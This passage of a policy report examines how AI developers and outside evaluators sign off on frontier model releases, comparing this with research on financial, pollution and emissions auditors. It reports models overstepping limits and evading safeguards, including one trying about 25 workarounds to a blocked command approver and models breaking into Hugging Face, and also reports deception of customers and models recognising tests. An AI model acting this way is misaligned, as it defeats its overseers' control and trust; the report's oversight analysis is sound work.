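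Both companies relied on the evidence that favoured a launch. Anthropic trusted staff impressions over worrying benchmarks, while OpenAI trusted quantitative results over the unease of some staff. These two cases were picked because they were controversial, so they can't establish a habit. Each decision also had some justification, since Anthropic's benchmarks had stopped being informative and the doubts at OpenAI were vague. To judge whether OpenAI should have listened, we would need to know how often its testers felt that an update was slightly off and it turned out to be fine.

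OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor. The update was one of a series, and postponing it for a couple of weeks would probably have done little harm. A tendency to give welcome evidence more weight therefore fits the facts better than a calculation about the disadvantages of delay. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that companies trust numbers more than impressions.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch. The pledge matters most in cases like the Thursday example.

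### Anthropic's new policy

A developer can also avoid a close call by changing the rule that would have created it. Nineteen days after launching Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced a version of its policy that dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that it had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be beyond any one company. It also argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. In the Risk Report that followed, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society because it allowed the company to do useful things, such as safety research and informing the public about AI.

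Gan's result for a laboratory that slows down alone gives this some support. But a company can use the same argument to justify continuing at almost any level of risk, as long as it believes its rivals are worse, and the company itself judges whether they are.

The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February, the same day it announced the new policy. It already had signs from training that this model would be much more capable than Opus 4.6. However, a policy of that length presumably took months to write, and reaching the old policy's next research threshold would not in itself have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the security it required. The obstacle was the threshold after that, which required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the model. That level of security is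 far harder to provide.

Anthropic also changed what it measured. Under the old policy, it asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April, it asked whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one. Progress had run ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

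In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.5 that a confident rule-out was becoming increasingly difficult. By February the case for one was more tenuous than ever, and in April the company was less confident again. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research but with noticeably less conviction. One would expect this pattern if models were getting closer to a threshold they had not yet crossed, but also if each approval made the next one easier to accept.

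Anthropic also made a less noticed change to a biology test in which experts wrote instructions for making a dangerous virus with the model's help. Anthropic counted their critical mistakes out of 18, and in earlier rounds an average below 4.5 would have been an important warning. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought the new figure better reflected how hard it is to turn a protocol into a real virus. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 mistakes. But the group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so a somewhat better model could have triggered the old warning and not the new one.

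### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its own exception when it rewrote the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, under the conditions described earlier. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its safeguards could no longer reduce the danger by as much.

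This makes sense for some kinds of harm. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from one company's unprotected model, strict controls at a second company achieve less. It makes less sense for harms that depend on the particular model, such as a model sabotaging the company that uses it, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models less likely to cause them.

The clause could weaken restraint before anyone uses it, because staff who ask for a delay know that a competitor's launch may lead the developer to lower the standard. But the developer must disclose when it uses the clause, so outsiders would at least learn that the standard had fallen. Anthropic's revision was also public, but it went further because it removed the commitment to pause, and that removal did not depend on a rival's actions.

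### Models that Anthropic kept back

The same companies have held back when their rules did not require it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, a decision it said its scaling policy had not required. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Mowshowitz reports that in a test on the Firefox browser it fully succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, to use for defence.

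The decision is good evidence that developers don't always release what they can sell, but weaker evidence about how they behave when waiting would badly hurt their business. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's own earlier models, and a company with a large lead risks less by delaying. Anthropic also had selfish reasons for caution, because many of the likely victims of a hacking spree would have been its customers, and investigators might have traced the attacks to its model.

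Anthropic held the model back from public release but was quicker to approve it for its own staff. For the first time, it held a review before widespread internal use, and the review lasted 24 hours. Staff later saw some reckless behaviour. In one case that Mowshowitz describes, the model was moving code when the program that approved its commands stopped working. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 ways to get round the block, until the user caught it. A longer review might also have missed this, since the problem arose from an unusual fault during ordinary work.

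In August, Anthropic said it had no plan to release a still stronger internal model, which it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing its broader AI development. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, so its published ratings can get worse.

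Anthropic also chose caution in an earlier close call. In 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. This was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. They were ready when the model launched, so applying them didn't require a long delay.

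### The runs that OpenAI paused

OpenAI has confirmed that it slowed training in the summer of 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its test environments and extend its monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs and looked for better evidence that the models behaved as intended.

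OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If an automated alert pointed to a serious breach, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to continue, the reverse of what the two anonymous employees had described.

The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July, when the models also compromised some of the company's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). After that, the downsides of caution were smaller relative to those of pressing ahead. The preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to know whether that evidence alone would have been enough to prompt the pause.

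An earlier delay wasn't prompted by such an accident. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and modify, a week before its planned release. Analytics Insight reports that chief executive Sam Altman wanted more safety tests and further review of high-risk areas, and that this was the second postponement. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. A company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so further testing matters more before an open-weight release than before an update like the one to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed in about a day.

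OpenAI's pause in 2026 was also a small test of how rivals respond. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that it came days after Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios thought the disagreement could put their releases on different timetables. OpenAI paused anyway, but it stopped training the models it meant to release for only two weeks.

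## How free are outside evaluators to withhold approval?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to hold those models back. An *outside evaluator* is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model or reviews its safety assessment, and it has no launch of its own to protect. But the procedures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require an outside evaluator's approval for a release, so an evaluator can withhold only a favourable statement. Withholding it matters only if the evaluator can bear the consequences and the public finds out.

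Some evaluators run their own tests on an unreleased model, as Apollo Research does when it looks for signs of scheming. Others read the developer's evidence and criticise the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Report. OpenAI chose the second kind of review for its open-weight model in 2025 because the experiments involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed the experiments in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

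### Time, computing power and money

Evaluators rely on developers for most of what they need. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped their usage, so they couldn't run large tests before launch.

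Such a cap does the most damage when testers are looking for rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of attempts, a test of thirty attempts would miss it about three times out of four.

Tests hard enough for current models are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the test.

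OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It does not disclose the amounts, but it promises that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure to approve, but an evaluator that wants future work still has a reason to be agreeable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because companies give access voluntarily. He thought this was why testing periods were short and access was limited.

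Developers also depend on evaluators, because praise from an evaluator nobody trusts is of little use to them. A company that dropped a respected critic after a bad report would make people suspect it had something to hide. But it could give that critic less time or a narrower question in the next evaluation, which outsiders would find harder to notice.

### What METR agreed to

METR took a little over seven weeks to review how Anthropic's Risk Report dealt with automated research. Anthropic shared the first non-public document on 6 March 2026, and METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its two final versions on 27 April. The non-public material included an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

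Under a mutual confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say publicly if it had. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had a general right to veto publication because the two organisations were still trying out the process. In future, METR wants the company to be able to make only redactions.

Anthropic weakened its veto over METR's review by letting METR say throughout that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why, although they wouldn't have known what was in it. Even an unused veto can affect a review if reviewers soften a draft to get it published. The published review shows little sign of that, since it calls Anthropic's evidence inadequate and criticizes the staff survey the company relied on.

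The same terms applied to METR's earlier three-week review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them. It also reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. But METR started work on 11 February, after the model's release, so its conclusions couldn't have delayed the launch.

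OpenAI's terms have been at least as strict. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A legal check for trade secrets is ordinary, but it is harder to see why a safety finding needs approval from a communications team. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 also require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. One excerpt treats the contract's own terms as confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to complain about them in detail.

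METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from developers' own use of AI. The participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement but warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The later GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation still needed approval, so the better terms had not become standard.

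### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research showed in early 2026 that an evaluator can refuse to give a verdict. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, then launched the model on 5 February, which left Apollo at most 12 days.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement written jointly with Anthropic for the system card, it added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

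The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty but took a different approach, publishing its findings on an early version of Opus 4.6 with a warning that the model might behave differently outside a test. It tested the model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier models. However, when shown one real conversation and one simulated one, it picked out the simulation 80 per cent of the time, more often than either earlier model. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely corroborated its own analysis.

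Both choices are defensible. The institute gave readers some information and told them how far to trust it, while Apollo avoided the risk that people would remember "no egregious misalignment" and forget the caveat. Apollo was also right that its results were weak evidence about the model. But its reason for stopping also bears on everyone else's tests. If the model could recognize Apollo's scenarios as tests, it may have recognized some of Anthropic's too, and the people signing off should have trusted those results less.

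### When an evaluator will not conclude

Anthropic published Apollo's statement and released the model. It said it was still interested in testing with Apollo and working on evaluation awareness. Its policy did not require it to wait. Anthropic would presumably have released the model on the same day if Apollo's assessment had been favourable, so only an alarming result could have changed the launch.

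This gives developers an incentive to keep outside testing short. An evaluator with less time is more likely to reach no conclusion, and if an inconclusive result never delays a launch, a short testing period protects the launch date. There's no evidence that Anthropic kept Apollo's testing short for this reason, and Anthropic's own staff were short of time too. But a short testing period could protect a developer's launch date even if the developer didn't intend it to.

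An inconclusive result can also get lost in a summary. As METR summarises the sabotage report, Anthropic listed external testing among the sources that had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. That was accurate, but an evaluator that decides its tests can't settle the question has also found no evidence, so someone who read only that sentence couldn't tell whether the result was inconclusive.

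The developer could instead treat the question as open, and delay the launch or restrict the release until someone can answer it. OpenAI already does something similar when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. But an evaluator could then block a harmless model indefinitely just by asking for more experiments. The evaluator would lose nothing from the delay, and Henry and Ottaviani expect evaluators in that position to be too strict.

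Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its system-card assessments up to July 2026. The entries after Opus 4.6 cover three OpenAI models and one from Meta, but none from Anthropic. Apollo gives no reason there. Either side might have ended the arrangement, or they might have failed to agree on a timetable.

A developer can also go without a formal outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request such a review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter.

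### The promise of employee-like access

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders look at much more. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the incident at the company's offices. They had two days at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The volume of material forced them to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

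METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the test ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and supplied devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. Although METR and Redwood had deeper access than in some earlier evaluations, they no longer had the right to disclose redactions independently.

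Anthropic then promised to bring in *embedded* evaluators, who work inside a company for a longer period with the same access as its employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one of these principles, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

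### Three dismissals in October

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

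Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

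OpenAI replied that an investigation had found all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that it had not dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns. It did not say what they had shared.

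Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right. A company's rules may forbid an employee to share the very document an evaluator needs. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources also said the case involved confidential information that had gone to an outside safety organisation. So contact with evaluators was probably at least part of the case, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

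Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make an evaluator's job harder. Much of what an evaluator learns comes from employees who volunteer that a test was badly designed or that a worrying result is missing from the file. An engineer who isn't sure whether a fact is confidential now has a strong reason to keep quiet. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later METR was among the evaluators OpenAI chose.

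### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

Apollo's terms are the most fully described. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI has about 200 safety staff of its own, by Kolter's count. The company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve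 OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

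This last rule is a real protection. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team reran a failed test until it passed. OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it, but readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something. Apollo could still publish the story if it found the failed runs in the records OpenAI had agreed to share.

The other three agreements differ widely. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.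 The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If that is true, Goodfire has less need than most evaluators to please OpenAI, but it still isn't an ideal judge of a company that might one day buy it.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say over much of what the evaluators would investigate.

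OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, pointed out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would not have ordinary employee access. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for caution, since evaluators who also work with its rivals could reveal its secrets to them, and it describes this as a first phase. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as better than nothing and read the pledge much as Korbak did. He also noticed that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own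 safety rules, which is the most important question about a hasty sign-off.

### Disagreements that companies let out

Evaluators who rely on voluntary access have still criticized developers' evidence and models. METR published its objections to Anthropic's evidence on automated research, and Anthropic did not use its veto. Apollo reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic published findings from the testing company Andon Labs in the system card for Opus 4.6, including that the model had lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices while operating in a simulated business.

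Criticism has also changed what companies write. Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR's questions and first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. If evaluators had insisted on full independence before starting work, they might have had no access and found none of these problems.

These examples don't show how often a company blocks or weakens a report. The public won't learn of a vetoed report unless the evaluator is free to say that it was writing one. The disagreements were also fairly easy for the companies to accept. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed both times that the risk was very low, and by then the model was already on sale. It would be a much harder test if an evaluator wanted to tell the public, a few days before a launch, that the company's safety assessment was wrong.

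OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week assessment with another of about eight weeks in early 2027. In the second assessment, Transluce would receive information on how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models.

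## What has research on auditors found?

Nobody has counted how often AI testers give way to pressure, because there have been few safety assessments and outsiders have seen little of them. Financial auditing has a much longer record. Investors can't verify a company's accounts themselves, so the company pays an accounting firm to examine its records and give an opinion. The company's reporting calendar sets the firm's deadline. An auditor who wants three more weeks to look into odd invoices is in much the same position as the specialist in the Thursday example.

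Auditors face pressure from the client, who can hire another firm next year, and from their own firm, which has agreed a fee and wants staff to finish in the hours it covers. An audit firm that hopes to keep its client resembles an outside evaluator, and a junior auditor with too few hours resembles a member of a developer's test team.

### Signing for work that nobody did

An audit programme is a list of steps, such as confirming a bank balance with the bank. Staff sign for each step as they finish it, and the partner who gives the final opinion relies on those signatures. In *premature sign-off*, an auditor signs for a required step without completing it or noting the omission, and no other step covers the gap. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) takes this definition from Alderman and Deitrick, who surveyed American auditors in 1982.

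According to *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off* (Bernardi and Arnold), Rhode found in 1978 that most American public accountants had signed off prematurely at least once. Later surveys produced very different figures. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 22 earlier studies. Raghunathan found that about 58 per cent of auditors had signed off prematurely during their careers. Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing found that 78 per cent had done so in the previous year. In McNair's sample of 150 staff accountants, only 21 per cent admitted it. The samples differed in size and seniority, so we can't tell from these figures whether the practice was spreading.

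They also can't show what share of audit work auditors skipped. An auditor who signs off 500 steps a year for four years and skips only one of them counts towards the 58 per cent the same as one who skips a step every day. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, concluded that the practice was not uncommon at the largest firms but did not appear to be frequent.

*The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) cites a finding by Margheim and Pany that auditors are more likely to sign off prematurely on steps they consider unimportant. The equivalent of such a step at an AI company would be a test that everybody expects the model to pass, as many staff expected of GPT-4o.

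### What happens as budgets tighten

Before an audit, a manager or partner sets a time budget. Staff who run over can ask for more hours, but they may also finish the work in their own time and not record it. Unrecorded work protects the quality of the current audit but damages the next one, because planners base future budgets on recorded hours. If a job takes 50 hours and the staff record 40, next year's team may get 40 hours or fewer. Similarly, if a team testing an AI model works through the night to finish in a week, a week can look like enough time for the next test.

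Kelley and Margheim (1990) matched staff auditors with seniors in a sample of 88 and found more unrecorded work on smaller audits, according to Pierce and Sweeney. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, looked more directly at how tight budgets were, using a sample of 260 senior auditors in Ireland. Harmful behaviour, including premature sign-off and hiding hours, increased sharply as budgets came to seem almost unattainable. The fee the client expected to pay influenced whether staff thought they could meet the budget. According to Nehme and colleagues, the seniors also reported that they would have met their budgets far less often without cutting quality or hiding hours. Some budgets therefore looked realistic only because staff had used these practices to meet them.

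Nehme and colleagues also cite work by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan, who found that premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened but fell again when they became extremely tight. Perhaps auditors stop trying to meet a budget that seems hopeless. In 1999, Pierce and Sweeney surveyed trainees at four of the five largest firms in Ireland and compared the answers with those from Otley and Pierce's study. Auditors were cutting quality less often in response to tight budgets but more often overall, so something other than budgets was also responsible. Joshi's (2025) review of research in Asia describes the evidence on time budgets and audit quality as mixed.

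A deadline may also harm audits less than a shortage of hours does. *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* (Kelly, Margheim and Pattison) found that senior auditors felt deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. But both senior and junior auditors associated budget pressure more strongly with poor audits. An AI company's launch date is a deadline, while its supply of testers and computing power is closer to a budget. The company could relieve some of the pressure by adding testers and computing power without moving the launch, except where the testers need time to learn how to use the model.

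### What auditors will admit

All these surveys depend on people admitting to something that could get them fired. Pierce and Sweeney promised anonymity and still got usable replies from only 41 per cent of the trainees. Auditors who have skipped a step also have a good reason to remember the budget as impossible, so the reported link between tight budgets and skipped work may partly reflect excuses.

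Margheim and Pany's respondents predicted that they would be less likely to break the rules than a typical colleague. Bernardi and Arnold summarise this attitude as "I would not sin, but other auditors would", and tried to avoid its effect by asking auditors about somebody else. They gave 494 American auditors a story about a senior auditor who has run over budget and whose supervisor has refused more time, then asked how likely the senior was to choose each of four responses. On average, the auditors gave a 33 per cent chance that the senior would finish the work and report all the extra hours, and a 41 per cent chance that the senior would finish but report only some of them. They rated stopping when the budget ran out and signing anyway as the least likely response, at under 13 per cent.

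Bernardi and Arnold also varied the story at random. When the senior had a history of missing budgets, the auditors thought the senior was more likely to hide hours but no more likely to sign off prematurely. Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern among 200 managers and partners in seven Western European countries. Random variation makes these findings better evidence about causes than an ordinary survey, but they still show only what auditors expect of an imaginary colleague.

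### The experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided the problem of self-report by measuring the same pollution the auditors were supposed to have measured. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator over two years for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their smoke and waste water and report the readings to the regulator. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that an honest audit would cost much more at most of the plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

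The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
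- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that such checks were possible. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

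Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85 per cent of readings within the limits, while the engineers found about 56 per cent at the same plants. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, with 39 per cent of the auditors' boiler-smoke readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

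In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution under the new rules than when the plant was paying them. Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, but that can't explain the whole result.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest but useful drop. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The improvement was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference was due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard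 deviations.

### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks.

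The effect of paying auditors for accuracy is the easiest to isolate because the bonuses began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses started. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. When engineers rechecked a plant under the old system, its auditor's later reports became more accurate, apparently because the auditor realised that someone might be watching.

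Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment tells us more about deliberate lying than about the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues describe. Auditors who invent a reading know it is false and can stop as soon as lying becomes unprofitable, but bonuses might not have the same effect on auditors who sincerely misjudge ambiguous evidence.

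### When inspectors compete for customers

Customers who need a certificate may prefer a careless inspector, so competition may not improve inspections the way it usually improves other services. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Most stations also repaired cars, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year.

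Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, one more nearby competitor would turn about one in every hundred failures into a pass. Bennett and colleagues found a similar result after allowing for each car's age, mileage and model, and for the neighbourhood.

To check whether competition, rather than something else about busy districts, explained their higher pass rates, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that appeared to test only the fleets of organisations such as city governments, universities and utilities, and so had no customers to lose. Nearby competitors did not make these stations more lenient. New stations responded more strongly to competition than established ones, presumably because they needed customers. Becker and Milbourn similarly found that credit ratings rose after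 a third agency entered the market.

Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should have failed passed through fraud. The average station in New York had fewer than two competitors within 0.2 miles, so removing all of these competitors would have prevented only one or two wrong passes in every hundred failures.

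### What the American regulator's figures measure

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of U.S. public companies, inspects a selection of audits each year. Its most serious category of finding, Part I.A, is for audits where inspectors think the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. This is very close to this report's definition of a hasty sign-off.

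The rate of these findings has varied widely. For the four largest firms together, it rose from 12 per cent of inspected audits in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Across all inspected firms, it was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. In the 2025 inspections, the rate for the four largest firms fell to 8 per cent. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, give figures of 5 per cent for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. Audits of brokerage firms did much worse, with inspectors faulting 66 per cent of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

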